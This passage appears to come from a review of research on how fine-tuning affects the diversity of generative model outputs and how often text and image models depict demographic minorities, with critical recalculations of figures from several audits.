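These figures mostly describe fairly common outputs, because an answer with a 5% share is missing from 16 draws 44% of the time, and top-p sampling had already removed some of the rarer ones. But the sampling settings do not explain the drop after fine-tuning. The base model scored 0.37 at its recommended settings, so the matched settings lowered its score far less than fine-tuning did.

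### Training data or training method?

Think and Instruct went through the same training stages but lost their diversity at different ones, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the training data. Think lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate two teacher models, whose solutions probably cover a narrow range. Instruct learned from more sources and kept more diversity at that stage. Preference optimisation then removed over a third of Instruct's remaining diversity, but only about a tenth of Think's.

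This comparison is suggestive but not a clean experiment, because Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model. Its 38% loss is therefore a net figure, measured after the second round of examples had restored some of the variety that the first had removed. The lineages also finished at almost the same level, so the data seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost overall.

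The largest contrast in the table is between methods. RL-Zero, which used no supervised examples or preference pairs, kept 93% of the variety, partly because most of its variants changed little from the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, those variants answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

One RL-Zero variant, trained longer on programming, is a better test because it improved greatly. It solved 66.5% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval on the first attempt, up from 1.6%. The semantic diversity of all its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but fell from 0.12 to 0.07 among correct programs. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so leaving out the penalty does not always make overall variety collapse immediately.

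Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before answering had narrowed the Think models' answers. They made the models answer directly and concluded that this restored diversity on none of the tasks, but their figures show exceptions for summaries. On a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, so the added variety may consist largely of poor summaries. On most other tasks, diversity changed little or fell, which supports the view that the narrowing is in the model's learned probabilities.

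### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied outputs, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. This part of the loss is welcome. To separate it from a loss of legitimate outputs, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with automatic checks and calculated semantic diversity twice, once for all 16 outputs and once for the correct ones. If $D_a$ is the first score and $D_c$ the second, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

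$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The paper calls this remainder genuine narrowing. It accounts for 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and for 57% to 64% on the maths tasks. It accounts for 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval.

The average scores in the paper's appendix give the same order but not always the same percentages. The following table shows the formula's results for the base model and the final Instruct model.

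| Task | Base, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, all outputs | Instruct, correct only | Loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The largest discrepancy is on MBPP, where the averages imply 62% instead of 38%, so the exact split is uncertain. The correct-only scores also cover different problems for different models, because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice. This matters most on HumanEval, where by one of the study's counts the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, which leaves very few for the comparison.

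Even the base model's correct maths answers had little variety, with a Vendi Score of 1.7 on GSM8K, and the fine-tuned models scored between 1.3 and 1.6. The drop on IFEval, from 3.2 for the base model's correct answers to about 2.1 for the final Instruct model, is more worrying for rare outputs because a request to write something in a given format has many good answers.

Tasks such as PRISM, where losing a perspective would matter most, have no automatic check. Karouzos and colleagues could therefore measure how much answers to contested questions had narrowed, but could not identify which viewpoints had disappeared.

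### Counting usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable verdict on fine-tuning by asking how many different usable outputs a user gets from a fixed number of attempts. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with fine-tuned versions on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical results on all the inputs. The effective semantic diversity of $K$ outputs is then

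$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{K}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and those 8 all behave differently. Its score is the number of different valid behaviours divided by the number of programs written, which is 8/32, or 0.25. If a fine-tuned model also writes 32 programs, and 24 are valid but show only 12 different behaviours, it scores 12/32, or 0.375. The fine-tuned model gives the user more usable ideas, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

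Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning had higher effective diversity than their base models, by about 1.3 standard deviations for programs and 1.5 for stories. On an embedding-based measure that ignores whether the programs work, the same models scored 2.3 standard deviations lower than their base models. Among valid programs, they also repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The gain in effective diversity therefore came from producing more valid programs, which outweighed the extra repetition.

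Shypula and colleagues adopted a pairwise version of the measure to handle different numbers of valid programs, but its printed definition counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that writes 16 identical valid programs and 16 invalid ones would therefore score 0.52, while a model that writes 32 identical valid programs would score 0. The measure for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the two quality scores, but those scores come from a language model, which may favour the style of other fine-tuned models.

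The two studies' results are compatible because the studies use different denominators. The choice of denominator also matters for a rare output. Suppose 25% of a base model's outputs are usable and a rare kind makes up 10% of those. The rare kind then appears 25 times in 1,000 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the usable share to 80% but halves the rare kind's share of usable outputs to 5%, it appears 40 times. It has become more common per attempt, even though it makes up half as much of a dataset built from the usable outputs.

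### Simulated people with the same associations

Researchers who use models in place of human participants need the simulated individuals to differ from one another as well as give varied answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for such differences in models with seven billion parameters. In one experiment, each model played 150 people and, twice per person, named the colour it associated with each of 199 words.

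Two answers can differ because people have different associations or because each person answers somewhat randomly. To separate these causes, Murthy and colleagues compared the colour distance between one person's two answers, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, with the average distance between different people's answers, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$. If everyone had the same associations, the two distances would be about equal. For each word, the measure of conceptual diversity is the average over all people $s$ in the group $S$:

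$$d_w=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Real participants averaged 15.82, and every model scored well below that. Models aligned through human or AI feedback were generally no more diverse than their counterparts without it, and often less. Raising the temperature increased diversity only a little. Giving each simulated person a race, gender, home town, age and job increased diversity less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt.

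In a second experiment, people and generative models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each item. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was far lower for most generative models, and alignment reduced their estimates by about 0.08 on average.

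Murthy, Ullman and Hu's study is weaker evidence about fine-tuning as a whole than the OLMo 3 study. Their summary for general readers, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), describes a loss of diversity relative to "base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts". But the only base model in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that they left it out of both sets of results. The remaining pairs compare aligned models with other fine-tuned models. In most pairs, the two models were trained separately after pretraining, so some of the difference in diversity could come from their supervised examples.

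### Selecting faces for quality

None of these measures counts how often a minority appears, but an older experiment with images did. *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022) examined StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, and EvolGAN, which searches for random inputs that lead to better pictures. EvolGAN made up to 40 tries per picture and used an automatic quality score to choose the result. According to software that classified the faces by ethnicity, the share of Black faces fell from 4.64% to 0%, while the share of white faces rose from 71.55% to 81.25%.

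EvolGAN shows what can happen when a system optimises each output for quality without regard to the whole set, although it does not fine-tune the generator. In a separate analysis of four ethnic groups, Zameshina and colleagues found that the quality score correlated at 0.16 with membership of the largest group and between −0.08 and 0.02 with membership of the others. Repeatedly choosing the best of many pictures can turn such a small advantage into a large difference in the groups' shares of the selected pictures.

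They measure the damage with a formula for diversity loss. If $f_i$ is the target share of group $i$ and $f'_i$ is its actual share, then

$$\Delta = 1-\min_{i:\,f_i>0}\frac{f'_i}{f_i}$$

The loss is 0 if every group meets its target and 1 if any group disappears. If the share of men in a set of nurse biographies falls from 10% to 2%, the loss is 0.8. Zameshina and colleagues use the original generator's shares as the targets for EvolGAN, so its loss is 1 because Black faces are missing.

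Unlike the Vendi Score, this formula gives a group with a 0.5% share as much weight as one with 50%. That makes it sensitive to rare groups but also to chance. If a 0.5% group happens to be missing from a sample of 100, the formula still gives the maximum loss.

The face percentages may also come from a small sample. A share of 81.25% is 13 out of 16, though larger samples can also produce it. A group with a true share of 4.64% would be absent from about 47% of samples of 16 pictures, but from only about 0.05% of samples of 160. The strength of the finding therefore depends heavily on the number of faces.

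### Men and women in OLMo 3's stories

Gadhia and colleagues compared demographic shares in language models' output much more recently. Their prompts gave a worker's occupation and education but not gender. Each version of OLMo 3, from the base model onwards, generated 160 stories per occupation across four temperatures. Another model then labelled the worker in each story as male, female or neither.

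The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, so the first increase is better established than the later ones.

The effect on a minority depends on the occupation. In an invented example, the base model makes 12% of nurses men and 2% of carpenters women. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 3.14, an average across 15 occupations, lowers men to 4.2% of nurses and raises women to 6.0% of carpenters. The same change can therefore under-sample one minority while making another more common. *How far can bias go?* (2024), an earlier study of the first OLMo model, found that the model amplified gender imbalances in its pretraining data. According to Gadhia and colleagues, instruction tuning then partly reduced these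 imbalances.

How often the supervised examples mention women and men does not explain the shift. Words for women and girls were only 7.7% more frequent than words for men and boys, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The examples may still have caused the shift in another way.

Semantic diversity rose as the share of men fell. By the end of training, it was about 0.3 standard deviations higher than in the base model for stories about both men and women. Karouzos and colleagues found that it fell sharply in the same model family, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the task and the prompt. Gadhia and colleagues had to give the base model a text to continue, beginning "The nurse is", whereas they gave the fine-tuned versions an instruction. This difference could have affected both the variety of the stories and the share of men.

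When the prompt stated the gender, the final model's stories about men were 0.84 standard deviations more diverse than the base model's, but the diversity of stories about women did not clearly change. Fine-tuning can therefore change the variety within a group even when the prompt fixes the group's share.

### Why overall spread cannot stand in for a minority's share

Most comparisons between base and fine-tuned models measure overall semantic spread. This spread can fall even if rare outputs remain as common as before, and it can stay the same even if they disappear.

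Suppose a model writes biographies of nurses, choosing among equally common life stories independently of gender. A hypothetical program measures the distance between two biographies, counting 0.9 if their life stories differ and adding 0.1 if the nurses' genders differ. The base model uses 10 life stories and makes 10% of nurses men. Two random biographies tell different stories 90% of the time and differ in gender 18% of the time, so their average distance is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.18$, or about 0.83. The table compares three possible results of fine-tuning.

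| Model | Share of men | Life stories | Average distance | Diversity loss for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Tuned, version A | 10% | 2 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Tuned, version B | 0% | 10 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Tuned, version C | 0% | 25 | 0.86 | 1 |

Version A loses 43% of the base model's semantic spread, but men appear in its outputs as often as before. Version B keeps 98% of the spread but never writes about a man. Version C would look like an improvement in a study of overall diversity, even though it also produces no male nurses.

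To find such losses, researchers have to count the attribute itself in both models' outputs. Gadhia and colleagues collected 160 stories per occupation from each model, which is enough to reveal a large shift in the balance of men and women. Detecting a change in how often a small ethnic group appears would require thousands of outputs from each model.

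## Do current models depict minorities less often than they occur?

Most audits of finished models compare their outputs with a census or a labour survey instead of a base model. Recent audits of this kind have found that models depict some minorities far less often than they occur, especially Black workers and older people, and depict others more often than they occur. The same group can be nearly absent from one model's outputs but dominate another's. The audited models date from 2025 or earlier, so this evidence doesn't cover the newest ones.

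### Gaps, ratios and entropy

When a group's real share is known, the simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, the model's share minus the real share. In the earlier batch of 1,000 nurse biographies, the gap is −9 points for men but only −0.5 points for Native American and Alaska Native nurses, even though none of the biographies describe a nurse from that group.

The representation ratio shows such losses more clearly. It divides the model's share $p$ by the comparator's share $p^*$:

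$$R=\frac{p}{p^*}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the shares match. The ratio is 0.25 for men in the nurse batch and 0 for Native American and Alaska Native nurses. Zameshina and colleagues measured diversity loss in generated faces as one minus the smallest ratio of any group. Both measures are noisy for small groups. In 1,000 biographies, a model that matched the workforce could easily score 0.6 or 1.4 for Native American and Alaska Native nurses by chance.

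Entropy measures how evenly the outputs for one occupation are spread across groups. Audits usually calculate it with base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1 for two genders and 2 for four racial groups. The real nursing workforce, with 12% men, has a gender entropy of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for the batch with 3% men. A batch with 12% women and 88% men would also score 0.53, so a model can match the real entropy and still get the shares badly wrong.

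### Uniform shifts and exaggerated skews

An audit of many occupations can also separate two patterns. In a uniform shift, the model depicts a group too rarely, or too often, in every occupation. In an exaggeration, it makes mostly male jobs more male and mostly female jobs more female. To tell these patterns apart, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, fitted a logistic curve across occupations:

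$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m}=\alpha+\beta\,(b-b_{\text{med}})$$

Here $m$ is the group's share in the model's outputs, $b$ is its share in official labour statistics, and $b_{\text{med}}$ is the median official share. The intercept $\alpha$ gives the model's share at the median occupation, and subtracting $b_{\text{med}}$ from that share gives the shift. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the model's share rises with the official share.

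For women, with all models pooled, $\alpha$ is −0.85, $\beta$ is 13.26 and the median is about 36%. The intercept corresponds to a share of $1/(1+e^{0.85})$, or 29.9%, so the shift from the median is −6.1 points. On the same curve, occupations that are actually 26%, 36% and 46% female come out as 10%, 30% and 62%, so a 20-point difference between the lowest and highest becomes 52 points.

Van der Linden and colleagues convert the slope to 1.17, where 1 would mean no exaggeration, and class the effect as small. Near the middle of the curve, though, each extra percentage point of women in the workforce adds about 2.8 points to the model's share. The 1.17 seems to be an average over the whole range of occupations, and such an average can't rise far above 1 because the model's shares must stay between 0% and 100%.

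### Four models and 41 occupations

The audit covered GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each request named one of 41 occupations and asked for a profile of a worker in the United States, with fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The name comes first, so if a model fills in the fields in order, the name it generates largely determines the gender. Van der Linden and colleagues sent each request in a separate session, at default settings and with no instruction to balance the results. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million, but these sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million. They compared the profiles with official US labour statistics for 2023.

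In most occupations, the models gave nearly every worker the same gender:

| Model | Median share of the commoner gender | Median share of the commonest racial label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |

Average gender entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the labour statistics. These values correspond to occupations in which the minority gender makes up 2%, 9% and 17%, respectively.

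In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), most of the model's profiles were of the gender that is in the minority in reality. In 20 of these reversals, women were the majority in a mostly male occupation. For example, women make up 23% of chefs in the official figures, but between 59% and 100% of chefs in the models' profiles. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. Women were 85% of its software developers (20% in reality) and 78% of its engineers (15% in reality).

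Racial labels were also concentrated. Their average entropy was between 0.62 and 0.83 for three of the four models, compared with 1.31 in the official figures. Gemini's average was close to the official one, at 1.26, but its racial shares still differed from the real ones. It had the largest shortfall of White workers of the four models in the regression, and it labelled 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks as Hispanic.

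Averaged over all occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. White workers had the largest gap in points, but Black workers lost a far larger fraction of their real share. At the median occupation, Black workers make up about 11% of the workforce, but their share on the pooled curve is 0.3%. They appeared mainly in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

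Asian workers are over-represented on average but can still be too rare in a typical occupation. Mistral made about 97% of biologists Asian, compared with a real share of about 10%. But the regressions that van der Linden and colleagues prefer, which give less weight to extreme occupations, put Asian workers 3 to 4 percentage points below their real share at the median occupation in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek.

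### Why the figures for women change sign

Three of the four models have a positive shift for women, and the simple average of the four shifts is +4.8 points, but the pooled estimate is −6.1 points. Van der Linden and colleagues do not explain the conflict, and their text describes women as modestly over-represented on average.

The likely cause is the method of fitting. The headline figures come from a robust regression, which reduces the influence of outlying occupations. The paper's appendix also gives coefficients from an ordinary regression, and converting these to percentage points produces a different result for Gemini:

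| Model | Shift for women, robust fit | Shift for women, ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | +1.4 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | about +10 |

In the ordinary fit, all four shifts are positive. Gemini reversed the gender majority in more occupations than any other model, and a method that discounts such cases would lower Gemini's curve. The pooled intercept of −0.85 is close to Gemini's −0.93, so the pooled estimate seems to reflect Gemini rather than an average of the models. The negative pooled intercept is therefore weak evidence of a general shortage of women.

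The published significance tests do not show whether the models depict women less often than they occur, because they compare the fitted share of women with 50%, not with the real 36%. None of the four models differs clearly from 36% at the median occupation, given the standard errors of the ordinary fits. The evidence that the models depict too few Black workers is much stronger. The ordinary fits put their share at the median occupation between 0.04% and 2.2%, depending on the model, and all four estimates are far below the real 11% even after allowing for their standard errors.

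### Hispanic workers counted twice

The gap for White workers has a different problem. The official statistics used for comparison treat Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so they count a White Hispanic worker as both White and Hispanic, while the models almost always gave each person one label. A model that matched the US workforce perfectly would therefore appear to under-represent White workers if it labelled every Hispanic worker only as Hispanic.

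According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 76.5% of employed people in 2023 were White and 18.8% were Hispanic, and about 89% of Hispanic people in the labour force were also White. Counting this 89% only as Hispanic would lower the White share by about 17 points, to 60%. A model that reproduced the workforce exactly would therefore show a White gap of −17 points if each person it depicted had a single label.

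The effect is probably a little smaller in the 41 audited occupations. If both sets of shares added up to 100%, the four average gaps would sum to zero, but they sum to −11. The official shares in these occupations must therefore total about 111% on average, compared with 115% for the whole workforce. This implies an average Hispanic share of about 15%, of which White Hispanic workers account for about 13 points. Between 13 and 17 points of the 31-point White shortfall are thus likely an artefact, leaving a real shortfall of roughly 14 to 18 points.

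Housekeepers are an extreme case. Official figures put them at 74% White and 52% Hispanic, with some workers counted in both groups. Gemini labelled nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, which gives a White gap of about −74 points. But if 89% of Hispanic housekeepers are White, only about 28% of housekeepers are White and not Hispanic, so the comparable gap is about −28 points. The Hispanic surplus of 48 points needs no correction, because both sources count every Hispanic worker as Hispanic. The Black and Asian gaps hardly change, since only 5% of Hispanic people in the labour force are Black and 1% are Asian.

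The audit's claim that the models nearly erase mixed-race identity fails this check. Van der Linden and colleagues estimated the real share of "multi-race" workers by adding the four official percentages and subtracting 100. For cooks, the sum is 132.9%, so they report that 33% of cooks are multi-race, compared with almost none in the models' profiles. However, they acknowledge in their appendix that Hispanic workers largely account for the excess over 100%.

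Hispanic workers account for all of it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data guide, *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, the individual race groups exclude people who report two or more races, who made up about 2% of the labour force in 2023. The models gave multiple labels to fewer than 1% of workers, so they may still under-represent mixed-race people, but by one or two percentage points rather than the reported 10 to 40.

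Double counting Hispanic workers does not explain the finding that racial labels are too concentrated. For the whole workforce, the overlapping shares, rescaled to total 100%, have an entropy of 1.41. Counting Hispanic workers only once raises it to 1.53. The double counting therefore understates the real workforce's diversity, so the models' shortfall in variety is, if anything, larger than reported.

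### Omission in open-ended stories

The Modal Worker prompt asked directly for gender and ethnicity, but in ordinary use a model more often conveys them through names and pronouns. The earlier *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) examined this case in 500,000 short texts about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Five models from 2023 wrote the texts in response to prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender.

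Shieh and colleagues measured omission in the half of the prompts in which no character had power over another. They used the representation ratio to compare the characters with the US census. The median ratio for White characters was at least 1.25 in every setting. For racial minorities, it ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10.

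These ratios depend on how the study inferred race from first names. Shieh and colleagues mainly used Florida voter records, in which people state their own race, to calculate the share of people with each name who belong to each racial group. They then divided each character among the groups in those proportions. A character named John, for example, counts as 88% White and 12% other groups.

This method works well on average for real people, but it can hide the absence of minorities in generated text. A model that named every character John would appear to write about minorities 12% of the time. In the 250,000 neutral stories, the five models used the name Sarah about 34,000 times and John about 33,000 times, so common names add many fractional counts of minority characters. No name was more than 24% likely to belong to a Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and few were more than 10% likely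 to belong to a Native American or Alaska Native. The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders could therefore come from stories with hardly any recognisable Pacific Islander characters.

Minority names became much more common when the prompt added a person in a weaker position. The name Maria appeared 550 times in the neutral school stories. In stories that paired a star student with a struggling one, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. This is closer to what Dhingra calls stereotyping, since the group appears but mostly in a reductive role. Counting names without noting their roles would make it look like an improvement.

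### Women's shares across image generations

Image audits replace written labels with software that estimates gender, race or age from a face. Gupta and Brown (2026) used this approach in *Newer Is Not Fairer* to track gender across four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. They generated 8,000 pictures of workers in 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female, using five wordings of the prompt.

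Men appeared in 77.0% of pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from version 3 Medium. Women make up about half of the workers in these occupations on average, so their overall representation ratio fell from 0.46 in version 1.5 to 0.38 in SDXL and then rose to 0.59. The published gaps also allow a separate calculation for each half of the occupations:

| Source | Women in the ten historically male occupations | Women in the ten historically female occupations |
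|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 20% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4% | 41% |
| SDXL | 3% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 5% | 55% |

The newest version improved only in jobs where women are the majority. In historically male jobs, where women are rare, it depicted them about a quarter as often as they occur, slightly less often than version 1.5 did. Women make up about 9% of real pilots, but their share in the pictures of pilots fell from between 12% and 20% in the earlier versions to 2% in the newest.

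These results differ from the text audits, in which models often made women the majority in male-dominated fields. They also differ from *Beyond the Prompt*, in which six image generators depicted every nurse as a woman. Stable Diffusion tends strongly to depict men, even in female-dominated occupations. SDXL, for instance, depicted only 31% of hair stylists as women, while the real share is 92%.

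The large gaps are probably real, but smaller differences are less certain. One of the researchers checked the gender software on only 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48. Some of the job categories used for comparison are also ambiguous. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% are women) or a maid (about 89%). Gupta and Brown report that GPT Image 1 produced 68.5% men in a small comparison, but 100 pictures cannot give that percentage, so the result deserves little weight.

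### Young faces, few older ones

A prompt without an occupation removes one source of stereotypes. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues used such a prompt, requesting a photorealistic portrait of a person, to generate 1,000 faces with each of eight open image generators, four Western and four Chinese. They compared the faces with estimates for the world population.

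People aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight models. Older people nearly disappeared. Of the eight rarest combinations of age, gender and race, seven involved people aged 60 or over. Age was the only attribute on which all the models erred in broadly the same direction, as the figures for gender and race show:

| Source | Women | Black people | People under 40 | Black women under 40 |
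|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% | 5.3% |
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% | 6.4% |

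Only two of the eight models, Kolors and Wan2.1, depict women at close to parity, although the average share across all eight is 42%. This variation also weakens the finding that Western and Chinese models are similar, which Wei and colleagues based partly on comparing the average of each group of four models. Women average 38% in the Western group and 47% in the Chinese group, but these averages hide most of the differences a user would notice, because individual models in the two groups range from 3% to 95%.

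The last column shows how a combination can be rarer than expected from its parts. The world figure of 5.3% is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the shares of women, Black people and people under 40. Wei and colleagues state at one point that no model reaches this figure, but their table lists Wan2.1 at 6.4%.

A better test of whether a model suppresses the combination is to multiply its own shares of young, Black and female faces, then compare the product with the share of young Black women it produced. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced 0.6% against an expected 2.3%, and Wan2.1 produced 6.4% against an expected 9.3%. Both shortfalls are too large to be due to chance in 1,000 pictures. FLUX and Qwen-Image also fall below their expected figures of 2.5% and 2.1%, but chance could explain those gaps. In the other four models, Black faces are so rare that the absence of young Black women adds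 no new information.

The prompt can change the results as much as the choice of model. Kolors produced 46.2% women when prompted in English but 0.3% when prompted in Chinese. Across the eight models, words for negative emotions such as sadness and fear shifted the faces towards middle-aged White men. A representation ratio therefore describes one model with one prompt, and different wording may reverse it.

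### When minorities appear too often

Some audits find that models depict minorities at many times their real share. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a person matching each set, including gender, race and sexual orientation. GPT-4o described 29% of these people as non-binary, 45% as men and 26% as women. No population survey finds a non-binary share near 29%.

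The same personas were 99% White and 0.05% Black, or about four of the 8,260 that GPT-4o generated over ten runs. The model therefore greatly over-represented one minority and almost never depicted another. Given the same questionnaires, GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas women and 0.1% non-binary.

A high share can also come from a stereotype. When Amidei and colleagues altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention, the non-binary share in GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%. They warn that such associations could present a minority identity as a disorder. These personas would have passed a gender diversity audit that checked only for missing groups.

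The difference from Shieh and colleagues' stories, in which non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, may come from the task as well as the models. Unlike a short story about two friends, a form with separate fields for gender and sexual orientation draws attention to those attributes. Neither study varied the task to test this.

### Common concentration, different directions

Converting some of these results to representation ratios puts the audits on one scale:

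| Group and source | Real share | Model's share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers at the median occupation, four text models | 11% | 0.04% to 2.2% | 0.004 to 0.2 |
| Women among software developers, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 85% | 4.3 |
| Women in historically male jobs, four versions of Stable Diffusion | 20% | 5% | 0.24 |
| Women among neutral faces, Proteus | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |
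| Women among neutral faces, SANA | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Black people among neutral faces, Qwen-Image | 17% | 20% | 1.2 |

Most of the audited models over-represented one gender, one racial label or one age group, but which group varied with the model, the occupation and the prompt. Black workers were scarce in the outputs of all four models in the Modal Worker audit, but there was no similarly consistent pattern for women.

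The audits reveal little about the smallest minorities, which are the groups most likely to disappear from model outputs. The labour statistics by occupation list only White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers, so van der Linden and colleagues could not check Native American nurses, for example, even with 10,000 profiles per occupation. Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category because neither software nor human raters could reliably tell them apart. Shieh and colleagues included Native Americans, but first names are a very weak indicator of that group.

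### Why a gap does not identify its cause

All these audits examined finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. For example, a finished model might depict 3% of nurses as men, when 12% of nurses in the workforce are men. If its base model depicted 12% as men, fine-tuning caused the whole shortfall. If the base model depicted only 1% as men, pretraining created the shortfall and fine-tuning reduced it by tripling men's share. The gap is −9 points in both cases, so only a comparison with the base model, like the one Gadhia and colleagues made for OLMo 3, can distinguish them.

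Van der Linden and colleagues argue that similar distortions in models from the United States, China and France suggest shared influences, such as common training data. That is plausible, but developers in all three countries also use similar fine-tuning methods, which could explain the similarity too. They suggest that Gemini shows greater racial variety because it was deliberately tuned for diversity. The audit did not test this explanation, but if it is right, fine-tuning made at least one model's outputs less concentrated.

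Comparing successive Stable Diffusion versions has the same limitation. The versions differ in both design and training, so the fall in women's share up to SDXL and its later recovery cannot be attributed to any one change.

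## Which distribution should the outputs match?

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six recent language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, 30 times to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between gender categories would make them 50.0%.

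By all three figures, these models produce too few men. Chance is unlikely to explain this even for the least skewed model, which made 23 of 30 characters (77%) women. At even odds, 23 or more women would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But the size of the shortfall depends on the comparator. In that model's output, men appear about a third as often as they do among real chief executives and a little under half as often as among residents. For a less skewed model, the comparator could also determine which gender is under-sampled. A model that made 40% of its chief executives women would over-sample women relative to real chief executives but under-sample them relative to residents. Someone who thinks fiction need not match any population would have no basis for calling either gender under-sampled.

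Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. Neither the prompt nor any number of outputs can determine which comparator should be the target.

### Distance between two distributions

A representation ratio describes one group at a time. To compare whole distributions, Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the average $M$ of two distributions $P$ and $Q$, measures the KL divergence of each from $M$, and averages the two results:

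$$\text{JSD}_2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no category in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when a category is missing from one side. For the chief executives, the formula gives these values:

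| Comparator | Women in the comparator | Divergence at 77% women | Divergence at 100% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chief executives | 33.0% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Equal categories | 50.0% | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The divergence measures the size of a skew but not its direction. A model that made every chief executive a man would also score 0.31 against equal categories, so an audit has to report each category's share as well.

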